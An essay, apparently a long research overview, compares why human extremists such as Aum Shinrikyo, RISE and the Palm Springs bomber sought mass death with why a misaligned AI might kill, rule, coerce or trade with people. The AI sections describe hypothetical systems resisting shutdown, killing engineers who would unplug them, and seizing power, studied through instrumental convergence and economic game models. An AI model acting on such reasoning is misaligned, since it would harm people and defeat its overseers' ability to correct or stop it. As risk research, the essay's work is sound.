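# Terminal and instrumental motives for mass destruction in humans and misaligned AI

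## Killing as an end, a means or a side effect

Research on catastrophic risk covers two kinds of agent that might kill people in enormous numbers. The first is a lone person or small group, outside any legitimate control, with a weapon of very great reach. The second is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Writers call both "rogue", but their motives are supposed to differ. A few people have wanted everyone dead, while most arguments about misaligned AI describe a system with some other goal, which kills because killing helps achieve that goal or because it takes no account of the people in its way. Researchers disagree about whether this difference would lead an AI to rule people, threaten them or wait, rather than commit omnicide (the deliberate killing of all, or nearly all, human beings).

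Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it picks actions that tend to bring it about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that words like "desire" and "resentment" make the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. According to the paper, a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor consciousness.

### Three ways a motive can lead to a death

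A terminal motive is a wish for something for its own sake, and an instrumental motive is a wish for something only because it helps to get something else. A man who poisons his brother out of hatred has a terminal motive for the death, but if he does it to inherit the house, his motive is instrumental. Killing can also be a side effect, as when a factory owner pours waste into a river to save money and people downstream die. The owner neither wanted nor needed those deaths, but did not bother to avoid them.

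In most cases, two thought experiments can show whether killing is an end, a means or a side effect. In the first, the victims survive but everything else goes to plan. Both poisoners have failed and will want to try again, while the factory owner has lost nothing. In the second, someone offers each poisoner the house without a death. The heir can accept and no longer needs to kill, but the offer is worthless to the man who hates his brother.

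The same cases appear at the scale of humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined omnicides by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or an AI. In the unintentional case, a machine economy covers farmland with solar panels because they are more profitable than crops, and people starve. In the case for individuals, small groups want humanity gone. In the case for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine to bargain for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails and most people die. The paper counts both of these last two cases as intentional, which is reasonable if the aim is to say who was responsible. But this groups the company, which wanted safety and would have accepted it on other terms, with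 people whom no terms would satisfy.

One of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios is hard to classify. An AI-run economy that no longer needs human workers harvests the living world, including people, for material and fuel. They classify this as intent to kill. But the system needs the matter and gains nothing from the deaths themselves, so it looks more like the factory owner than the heir, except that here nobody could survive the plan. The line between means and side effect is blurry in such cases, which come up often in arguments about AI.

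### A world in which one attacker is enough

These distinctions matter most in the setting that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something forbidden, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy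 civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

His threshold for devastation is lower than extinction. It is met if 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with household materials.

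A wish to destroy civilisation is mostly harmless today because almost nobody who has it can act on it. If one person's success were enough, the rarest motives in a population would matter more than the typical ones. If *N* people have the capability, and each independently has a chance *p* of using it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a capability whatever the punishment. If *p* is exactly one in a million and a million people have the technology, the chance of at least one attempt is 63 per cent. With ten million people it is above 99.99 per cent, and halving *p* lowers it only to 99.3 per cent.

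Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the overall risk from such technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Because he doesn't know how many attackers a disaster would take, he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude, and halving a number moves it by less than a third of one order of magnitude. Reforming most of the people who might attack would therefore reduce the risk surprisingly little.

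People in the residual have different motives, however. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. Some of these people would press a doomsday button, in the writer Émile Torres's image, while others mainly want people to see that they could. Paying an extortionist, or convincing them that payment will never come, could in principle prevent an attack, but neither would work on someone who wants the explosion.

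Bostrom also describes a danger that doesn't require unusual motives. In his "safe first strike" scenario, technology gives a decisive advantage to whichever power attacks first, so even ordinary governments have a strong incentive to attack. A misaligned AI of the kind most writers fear seems closer to these governments than to the apocalyptic residual. It would not want destruction for its own sake, and if it attacked, it might do so for the same reason a frightened government would.

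### Almost any goal, and some common needs

Bostrom's residual comes from a "recognizably human" range of motives, but an AI's motives need not fall within that range. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes this point with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so a very capable system could in principle care only about calculating digits of pi. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

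*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already includes values, and scenarios that assume the two are completely separate are highly unrealistic. This objection concerns which minds are likely, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns which are possible, and it applies to AI only to the extent that training resembles evolution. Even if intelligence and values are linked, the values need not be good, since the people in the apocalyptic residual are also products of evolution.

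Orthogonality alone does not imply violence. It is equally consistent with a benevolent superintelligence and with one that has a terminal motive for destruction. Deliberately building the second kind is one of the two routes to a rogue AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes. The prediction of conflict comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same things useful for achieving them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

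The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power and money would mean more or better chess, so it also has a reason to acquire them, with no built-in concern for who gets hurt. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the example. If the robot expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently, and nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. The same article lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways such systems might take what others own. The robot would choose among these only by what works. Omohundro adds that these tendencies operate unless something in the system's goals contradicts them.

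An agent could acquire, for purely instrumental reasons, a terminal motive to do harm. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, with the observation that an agent in a conflict might rewrite its goals to value retaliation for its own sake, then show its opponent the change to make its threats believable.

Bostrom ends his paper by describing when the pi-calculating AI would stop cooperating with people. It cooperates as long as that yields the most digits, and stops when it expects more digits from destroying the human species. It has no reason to kill anyone before then. People may be potential threats to it, and they are also made of matter it can use.

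### How far the need for power goes

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would lack such scruples or override them, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to do so. Part of his evidence is that the chatbot GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused for the right reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that can state a scruple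 might still not act on it when a great deal is at stake.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examines how much of the idea holds in a formal model. His agent moves through a decision tree and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, under rules that favour no outcome in advance and exclude no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of available "lotteries", the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about by some strategy. Tarsney treats the agent as having more power when this set is larger.

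Two of his results support the standard view. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent chooses the first position with probability 1, even if reaching it carries a small risk of a bad outcome.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will prefer. Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on its goal. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 per cent chance, leaving the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dreads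 one outcome and likes the rest equally will take the first option, while an agent that values only one outcome will take the second.

Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "an element of truth" but may predict little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal, than in a world of many strong actors, where trying to seize power is risky and closes off other things worth having. He leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. For example, friends who all defer to one another about pizza toppings each have absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not defer, power becomes at least partly a contest.

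A vulnerable world does not automatically meet Tarsney's condition. The ability to wreck civilisation is power over one kind of outcome, and using it may close off most others. This is especially so for an AI short of self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems could keep their electricity supply, chips and machines running without human labour. Before that point, an AI that wrecked civilisation would destroy what it depends on.

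### Four things a rogue could do

A rogue with the means to cause a catastrophe could try to cause human extinction. It could also seize control without mass killing, leaving people alive but permanently unable to decide what happens to them (disempowerment), threaten a harm and withhold it if people comply (coercion), or wait. Each of these possibilities needs its own argument. For extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence that an AI could cause terrible disruption doesn't show that it could leave nobody alive, because people live in scattered places and differing circumstances, and some can adapt.

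The table sets these options against three simplified agents.

| Option | A person who wants everyone dead | A person with a political demand | An AI that wants resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt extinction | Serves the goal directly | Defeats the goal: nobody remains to grant the demand or live under it | Serves the goal only if people cost more alive than dead and the AI can run its machines without them |
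| Seize control without mass killing | Useful only as preparation for killing | Serves the goal if control is enough to impose the demand | Serves the goal, provided it can hold on to control |
| Coerce | Useful only to gain time or means; compliance yields nothing this person wants | Serves the goal if the other side gives way | Serves the goal if people can hand over what it needs and will keep their word |
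| Wait | Useful only if a later attempt would have a better chance | Serves the goal if politics may move by itself or a threat will later carry more weight | Serves the goal if the AI's position improves faster than people's defences |

The first column has one real entry, killing, and the entries below it only prepare for it or delay it. In the other two columns, several options achieve the goal, and the agent can compare the resources and risk each involves. An agent with an instrumental motive can accept a substitute for killing, but one that wants the deaths themselves cannot, because no substitute would include them.

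An agent that kills as a means will accept a substitute only if one exists and the agent finds it at least as good. Critch and Tsimerman list a wish to end human suffering by ending human life among the motives for omnicide. That motive is instrumental, but a person who believes that only universal death will end the suffering is no more likely to accept a substitute than one who wants the deaths for their own sake. An AI's use for resources may also have no natural limit. Bostrom observes that even an AI built to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Any resources left to people would be a loss to such a system, though perhaps a very small one.

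When death would be a side effect, offering the system a substitute for killing barely makes sense. The machine economy that paves over farmland gains nothing from the starvation that follows, so nobody can offer it the same gain without the deaths. To survive, people would need the system to have a reason to spare them at some loss to itself. That reason could be a value it already holds, a use it still has for them, or a threat they can still make.

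## Humans who have wanted everyone dead

People whose only desire was for everyone to die are hard to find in the historical record. Most who have come close to that description also had a further goal, such as a purified world or an end to suffering, and believed that mass death was the way to achieve it. They therefore differ less clearly from a misaligned AI than the table suggests.

### Who would press the button

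Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would deliberately press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth could reach one. Torres argues that anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to be suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on their own survival afterwards, and would also have to want every other human dead. Torres reserves the term "true omnicide" for this combination.

Most violent organisations fail to meet at least one of these conditions. States and political terrorists generally want to survive, and they need other people to rule, convert or liberate. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. North Korea's leaders might think that launching missiles would help them dominate the world, but an all-out nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter,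 ruin harvests and weaken their hold on any territory they had won. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots accept their own deaths, but they do so to help their group survive.

This argument rules out only the intent to kill everyone. A government that hoped to win a nuclear war could still misjudge how many missiles it can fire before the climate effects kill everyone. Torres thinks far more people could cause such a disaster by accident than would ever cause one deliberately.

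Torres's test also misses some dangerous people because it requires them to be suicidal. Someone who wanted nearly everyone dead but hoped to live on with a few friends would fail the test and still be planning omnicide. Torres finds no notable group that has wanted to destroy both the world and itself. The 39 members of the American sect Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in 1997 expected to board an alien spacecraft, and did not try to kill the rest of humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted a world war but expected its own followers to survive it.

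The test does not cover a person's reason for wanting everyone dead, so someone could pass it out of hatred or pity. In a later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) lists four aims that a dangerous agent might have: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Torres describes these aims as "largely orthogonal" to motives, so knowing why someone is angry with the world does not determine what they would do to it.

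Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial civilisation. People might die in the process, but their deaths were not his goal. The Gaia Liberation Front called humankind a "virus" in its manifesto and wanted the planet rid of it. Both held radical environmentalist views and put wild nature first, but they reached different conclusions about how many people could stay. Someone who cares nothing for forests could also share the Front's aim because they want to end human suffering.

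According to Torres, many dangerous agents treat just one of the four aims as their ultimate goal. "Ultimate" must mean the last event they plan for, because it still makes sense to ask what they want that event to bring about.

### Beliefs that recommend extinction

Terrorists usually want to influence an audience, but human extinction would leave no one to influence. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) therefore begin *Existential Terrorism* by asking what cause extinction could serve. They find three ideologies that could provide one.

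One motive for mass destruction is called cathartic utopianism. Its adherents think the present world is so corrupt that it must perish before a better one can begin. Many expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain. Most wait for God or some other outside force to do the destroying, so the danger comes from those who think they have to start it themselves.

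Extreme environmentalists believe that humanity, or at least its civilisation, must end so that other species can flourish. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die. His willingness to die meets Torres's requirement about survival, but "millions" is far fewer than everyone.

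The remaining candidate is negative utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should minimise suffering, rather than maximise happiness as in ordinary utilitarianism. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out a problem with the strong version, which counts nothing except reducing suffering. It seems to make painlessly killing everyone a duty, because the dead do not suffer. Smart called someone who would do this a "benevolent world-exploder". As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group or individual explicitly adopt this view as a programme.

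The view also gives its holder a reason for restraint. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave the other half bereaved, hungry and probably ill. Torres notes in the article on who would destroy the world that a negative utilitarian should prefer a method likely to kill everyone over one that would leave more people suffering. By that reasoning, a negative utilitarian who doubted that an attack would kill everyone should not carry it out. Someone who simply hated people would not have this reason for restraint, since they would count every death as a gain.

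Kallenborn and Ackerman think it matters a great deal that all three ideologies can be shared. An individual can come to wish for universal death for private reasons, such as a depression that turns into murder-suicide on a global scale or a delusion that includes instructions to end the world. A group needs a belief its members can share. People join ordinary terrorist organisations because of a relative, a lover or a taste for excitement, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that any of these motives would lead someone to accept the end of the world. So the people most likely to want extinction are on their own, although a group would find it much easier to attempt.

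This is less reassuring if the members of a group don't need to know what they are working towards. Kallenborn and Ackerman say only that members must share a motive "in most cases". They also observe that cults often use social coercion. A leader who frightened followers into obedience, or hid the plan from them, could manage with much less agreement.

They conclude that the likelihood of terrorism causing extinction or the collapse of civilisation is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", though it is possible in theory. A direct attack would require scientific skill and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even a state-backed one. Terrorists would need much less to sabotage efforts to prevent some other catastrophe, or to distract governments from it, but that catastrophe would already have to be on its way. The estimate rests mostly on capability,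 which is the part of their judgement most likely to go out of date, because they name AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

### Aum Shinrikyo and RISE

Aum Shinrikyo began as a religious organisation. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and decided that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Aum ran for the Japanese parliament and lost. It then turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

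In a shorter version of their argument, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the catastrophe Asahara had in mind as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Aum taught that the survivors would be people "with great karma" and those whom the organisation protected. Of Torres's four aims, Aum's was to trigger an apocalyptic war.

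Killing was a means in this plan, but it was tied more closely to the end than a murder is to an inheritance. If the new world had replaced the corrupt one without bloodshed, Asahara would still have been its Christ. But a believer in catharsis thinks that the destruction does the purifying, and might not accept a bloodless transformation as the same event. Aum tried to win votes before it tried weapons, which fits the view that the killing was only a means, but this is weak evidence because a cult can contest an election while expecting Armageddon either way.

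*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a survey of criminal and terrorist interest in biological weapons, seems to contradict the view that groups like Aum killed as a means to something else. Carus writes that traditional terrorists use violence as a means, whereas "proponents of catastrophic terrorism view mass killing as the desired end". But he is contrasting these groups with people who kill to put pressure on governments. A group with no interest in governments can still kill for the sake of something else, and Aum's followers expected to live in the world after the war.

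RISE was much smaller. It formed in Chicago, apparently in November 1971, around two young men, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera. Koerner (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, quotes a scholarly case study that describes a six-page manifesto Schwandner kept in a binder in his apartment. Its premise was that mankind was destroying itself and the planet. The only way to preserve the environment, according to the manifesto, was to wipe out the human race except for a select group who would live in harmony with nature. Schwandner reportedly had eight couples in mind to repopulate the Earth. A police informant remembered that the "E" in the group's name stood for "Extermination".

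Carus writes that RISE was on the verge of releasing several biological agents when the Chicago police arrested its ringleaders. The pair fled to Cuba. Koerner says that the press treated them as incompetent fools, but that, according to the case study, their agents could at least have caused grave damage. Even grave damage in Chicago would have fallen far short of the manifesto's aim, because almost everyone in the world would have survived.

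Here too death served a purpose, and the purpose limited the choice of methods. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that a group that means to repopulate the planet has to leave it habitable. Schwandner had two goals, and only one of them required getting rid of other people. He wanted to protect the environment, which could have been achieved with everyone alive if people had stopped damaging it. He also thought the world would be better with only a small group of like-minded people in it, so the absence of everyone else was itself part of what he wanted, however they behaved.

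### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb destroyed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. It killed the bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. The clinic was closed at the time and the blast damaged no embryos, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

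Soon after the attack, an FBI official said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations", and the bureau was examining evidence of "antinatalist views" (Michigan Public, 2025). *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California) summarises an affidavit that attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". It describes this ideology as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

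*Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) sets out the different positions these terms cover in order of severity. Antinatalism is the view that having children is wrong. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, argues that a person who never exists misses no pleasure, whereas one who does exist is bound to suffer. Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, extends this view to every creature that can feel and holds that it would be better for all such life to cease. Promortalists add that sentient beings are better off dying sooner than later, whether they choose to or not. Bartkus called himself a promortalist, and in writings that investigators attribute to him, he speaks of "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life".

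"Nihilistic" is therefore a poor description of his professed beliefs. Baumgartner cites the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino for the distinction that nihilists think nothing has value, while efilists think suffering is so bad that stopping it is a moral duty. In his stated views, Bartkus comes closer than anyone in Kallenborn and Ackerman's article to being Smart's world-exploder, because he sought universal death in order to end suffering.

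It is less clear that Bartkus's stated philosophy explains the bombing. MCAC's *Suspect in Palm Springs Bombing Died in Blast, Officials Say* (2025) describes an audio recording in which a man says he is going to bomb a fertility clinic because he is angry. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that investigators did not at first know whether Bartkus had meant to die, though prosecutors later called the attack a suicide bombing. His manifesto recommended a death that was "preferably peaceful", but the bombing was violent. An explosion at a closed clinic also could not bring human extinction any closer. The attack makes more sense as a protest, although protesting to people fits poorly with wanting them all gone.

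Prosecutors also charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying materials for the bomb. Ding and colleagues write that the two men met in fringe online forums through a shared opposition to human procreation. If the allegations are correct, someone with a belief this rare can find at least one other person willing to act on it. The internet makes this easier than it was for Schwandner, who had to recruit his eight couples in person.

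### Death for the sake of something else

In all three cases, mass death was the stated means to another end. Asahara wanted a new world, Schwandner wanted to save nature, and Bartkus wanted suffering to stop. This supports the claim that many omnicidal people have a further aim that they believe only destruction can achieve. But "total destruction" fits only Bartkus, because Aum and RISE both planned for survivors.

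Some people want humanity to end by milder means than killing. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement agree that the Earth would be better off without humans, but they reject violence and coercion. James Lee, who thought much the same about humans, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010. He wanted people to stop having babies and the channel to broadcast programmes on how to "reverse human civilization". Police shot him after several hours of negotiation. Torres guesses that Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, which would end the species without killing anyone. If Torres is right, Lee did not need people to die to get what he wanted, unlike a promortalist, who thinks that people now alive should die soon.

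Nobody could have promised these people the milder version of what they wanted, which was a childless world for Lee and a humanity that mended its ways for Schwandner. But unlike someone who wants deaths for their own sake, they relied on a factual belief that nothing short of mass death would work, and evidence can in principle change such a belief. However, I know of no case where argument changed an omnicidal person's mind, and people who have reached this point may not be open to it.

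People with a grudge are the strongest candidates for a terminal motive. Torres considers Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, and thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button if their hatred had spread from their schoolmates to the world. That is a guess, but it describes a recognisable state of mind in which hurting people is an end in itself. Revenge does not always require deaths, though. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder in a dispute with his town, flattened several buildings with an armoured bulldozer, and sympathetic residents said he had gone out of his way not to injure anyone.

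Baumgartner describes an online network called No Lives Matter whose followers seek "societal collapse and total annihilation" and have no better society in mind. They seem to want destruction for its own sake. But some of the young attackers around such networks also wanted admirers. Baumgartner writes of two recent school shooters who hoped to be counted among earlier killers. People who want that kind of fame have some reason to leave others alive to admire them.

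This analysis relies heavily on what the attackers wrote and said. A manifesto may give the real reason for a killing, or it may rationalize a hatred that came first. If Bartkus was furious at having been born and found promortalism afterwards, his philosophy served his anger, and his underlying motive was closer to terminal. The evidence does not settle whether this was so, and there is even less evidence about Schwandner. The claim about further aims is well supported for omnicidal doctrines but only plausible for the people who hold them.

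### How far rarity reassures

Nobody has measured how many people want everyone dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that, among roughly 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give an estimate. It would be hard to get one from a survey, because many who say online that everyone should die do not mean it, and those who do mean it have good reason to keep quiet. Even organised groups can escape notice. Carus faults American intelligence officials for completely ignoring the emergence of Aum, which was openly hostile to the United States.

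Even if very few people want everyone dead, their rarity may offer little protection. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in ten million wants everyone dead and is prepared to act. That is 800 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose also that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year, independently of the others. By the formula used for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55 per cent in one year and over 99.9 per cent in ten years.

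Torres has applied the same arithmetic to accidents. If 500 people out of 10 billion have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in a decade, the chance of disaster within that decade is 99 per cent.

Assuming independence is more plausible for accidents than for deliberate attacks, because people who set out to kill everyone would face many of the same obstacles. A method that does not work fails for all of them, and a good government defence protects against all of them. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that some shared obstacle makes success impossible this year, and that without it each person has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. Each of the 800 still has an average chance of 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 55 per cent to 10 per cent. If the obstacle is permanent, the chance of at least one success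 is barely higher over ten years.

Attackers also affect one another. A failed attempt alerts the police, which makes the next one harder. It may also inspire imitators, and Bartkus left links to material by an earlier mass killer. Imitation would cluster attempts together, which lowers the chance of at least one success in a given year if the average number of attempts stays the same, but it could also raise that average.

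The assumption about capability inflates the result even more. A yearly chance of one in a thousand is very high for a task that nobody has come close to accomplishing. Carus examined more than 270 alleged cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century and found plenty of evidence that some people wanted to cause mass casualties, but that they lacked the capability to carry out their plans. Most of them were attempting something far easier than extinction.

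The table varies one assumption at a time. Every figure in the left-hand column is invented.

| Assumptions about the 800 people | Chance that at least one succeeds in a year |
|---|---|
| Each has a 0.1% chance, independently | 55% |
| Each has a 0.1% chance on average, but a shared obstacle stops everyone nine times in ten | 10% |
| Only eight have the necessary skills, each with a 0.1% chance, independently | 0.8% |
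| Each has a one-in-a-million chance, independently | 0.08% |

Some people with these beliefs are competent. Torres cites research that found the largest group among members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental organisation, to be "well educated" and "technologically literate" men. Someone without such skills might one day give an AI a destructive goal instead. The low figures in the table hold only while the means of mass destruction are unavailable, and a technology that made them available would probably do so for many of the 800 at about the same time.

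## The view that a misaligned AI would rule or trade rather than exterminate

Asahara, Schwandner and Bartkus each believed that only mass death would give them what they wanted. An AI that wants resources has no reason to begin with that belief, and it may find that it gets more from people by keeping them alive. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes the most developed case for this. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. His AI is misaligned and acquisitive, it gives human welfare no weight, and for most of the paper no government can punish it. He then asks what such an AI would gain from each way of treating people, as economists have long asked about kings and bandits.

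### Trade, theft and punishment

The AI in Thompson's model wants to make as many paperclips as possible, so it needs zinc, which people own. It moves first and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or pay to impose a sanction. A sanction recovers the zinc and hurts the AI, for example through a fine, a cap on its computing power or the loss of its internet access.

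The AI gets *S* if it steals and goes unpunished, *E* if it trades, and −*P* if it steals and people punish it, with *S* > *E* > −*P*. People do best when the AI trades. After a theft, they lose *H* if they do nothing and *C* if they punish the AI, and either loss could be larger.

Thompson solves the game backwards. People will punish a theft only if punishing it would hurt them less than tolerating it (*C* < *H*). In that case, the AI expects to be punished and buys the zinc. If punishing would hurt them more, the AI expects them to let the theft go, so it steals. The AI has the same goal in both cases, and only the burden of enforcement differs. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AIs, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive.

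The game gives the AI no way to weaken the people who might punish it. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to stop the engineer who kept trying to unplug it, and a zinc buyer facing sanctions has a similar reason to make the sanctions harder to impose. Thompson covers a world where sanctions no longer work, but not the struggle that might lead to it.

### Rivals, rulers and advance payment

In his first extension, no government can punish the local AI, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. The game now repeats forever. The AI can also "skim", or steal little enough that people stay. In each period it earns *S* from taking everything, *T* from skimming, *s* once people have moved production away, and *E* from paying for the zinc. Since *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*, honest trade now earns the AI the least. People never impose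 sanctions, because sanctions achieve nothing, but they leave for good after one full theft.

The AI therefore compares one large haul followed by small ones with a moderate haul every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of zinc that arrives next period. The AI skims when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains at once by taking everything. The left-hand side is what it loses in each later period as a result, discounted by one period. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by robbing them less. This market protects people only if some rival takes less. He suggests that a rival might do so because it has little use for zinc, is kinder, or is comparatively good at stealing.

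The second extension removes the option of exit, perhaps because one AI far outstrips the rest or because the AIs collude. Thompson here relies on the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 argument that a human ruler who dominates a whole society has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces, since impoverished subjects leave less to take. In this case, skimming becomes taxation, and the same inequality determines whether the AI taxes or plunders.

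In this example with invented figures, a ruler controls a village that can grow 100 sacks of grain a year. The villagers plant less if they expect to lose most of the harvest. The ruler chooses one share to take every year. The last two columns give the value today of everything the ruler will ever take.

| Share taken | Sacks taken this year | Harvest in each later year | Sacks taken in each later year | Total value if δ = 0.9 | Total value if δ = 0.5 |
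|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| 40% | 40 | 100 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| 70% | 70 | 40 | 28 | 322 | 98 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 20 | 280 | 120 |

A patient ruler (δ = 0.9) takes 40 per cent of the harvest, while an impatient one (δ = 0.5) takes everything this year and accepts poor harvests afterwards. Putting *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 20 into Thompson's inequality gives δ × 80 ≥ 60, so the ruler switches from plunder to taxation when δ reaches 0.75. No ruler in the table takes only 20 per cent, because a self-interested ruler leaves villagers just enough to keep them planting.

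Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient. It can make backups and has no natural lifespan, so almost all of its existence lies in the future. A patient AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more, as some human rulers have done. He also warns against training AIs to care only about the short term, because such an AI would behave like the impatient ruler if it became powerful. Supporters of this training hope it would give AIs less reason to seek power.

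An AI that could run for a long time may still be impatient. If it expects a rival or a newer model to displace it next year, it has little reason to protect what it could gain from ruling or trading with humans after that.

Thompson's third extension concerns an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many strong AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. It pays if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as what it could gain by doing something else. If the zinc is worth 10 on delivery and the alternative is worth 6, the AI pays as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40 per cent. Thompson adapted this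 game from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson calls this the bleakest of his scenarios. Yet in his model a patient AI pays people in full, which is better for them than taxation. People do this well because the AI can trade with them, steal from them or ignore them, but cannot force them to produce zinc by threatening to kill them. An AI that no government can punish could presumably make that threat, and people would then be living under a ruler again. Thompson does treat slavery as a version of the encompassing interest. A patient slave-owner would provide food, education and healthcare wherever these raised output enough to cover their cost.

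In Thompson's games, the worst outcome is that people lose everything they have produced. He argues that this happens only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is myopic, meaning that it cares too little about the future. None of the games includes killing as a move, so they cannot show whether an AI would kill people out of fear rather than to take their goods.

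### Reasons to keep people for later

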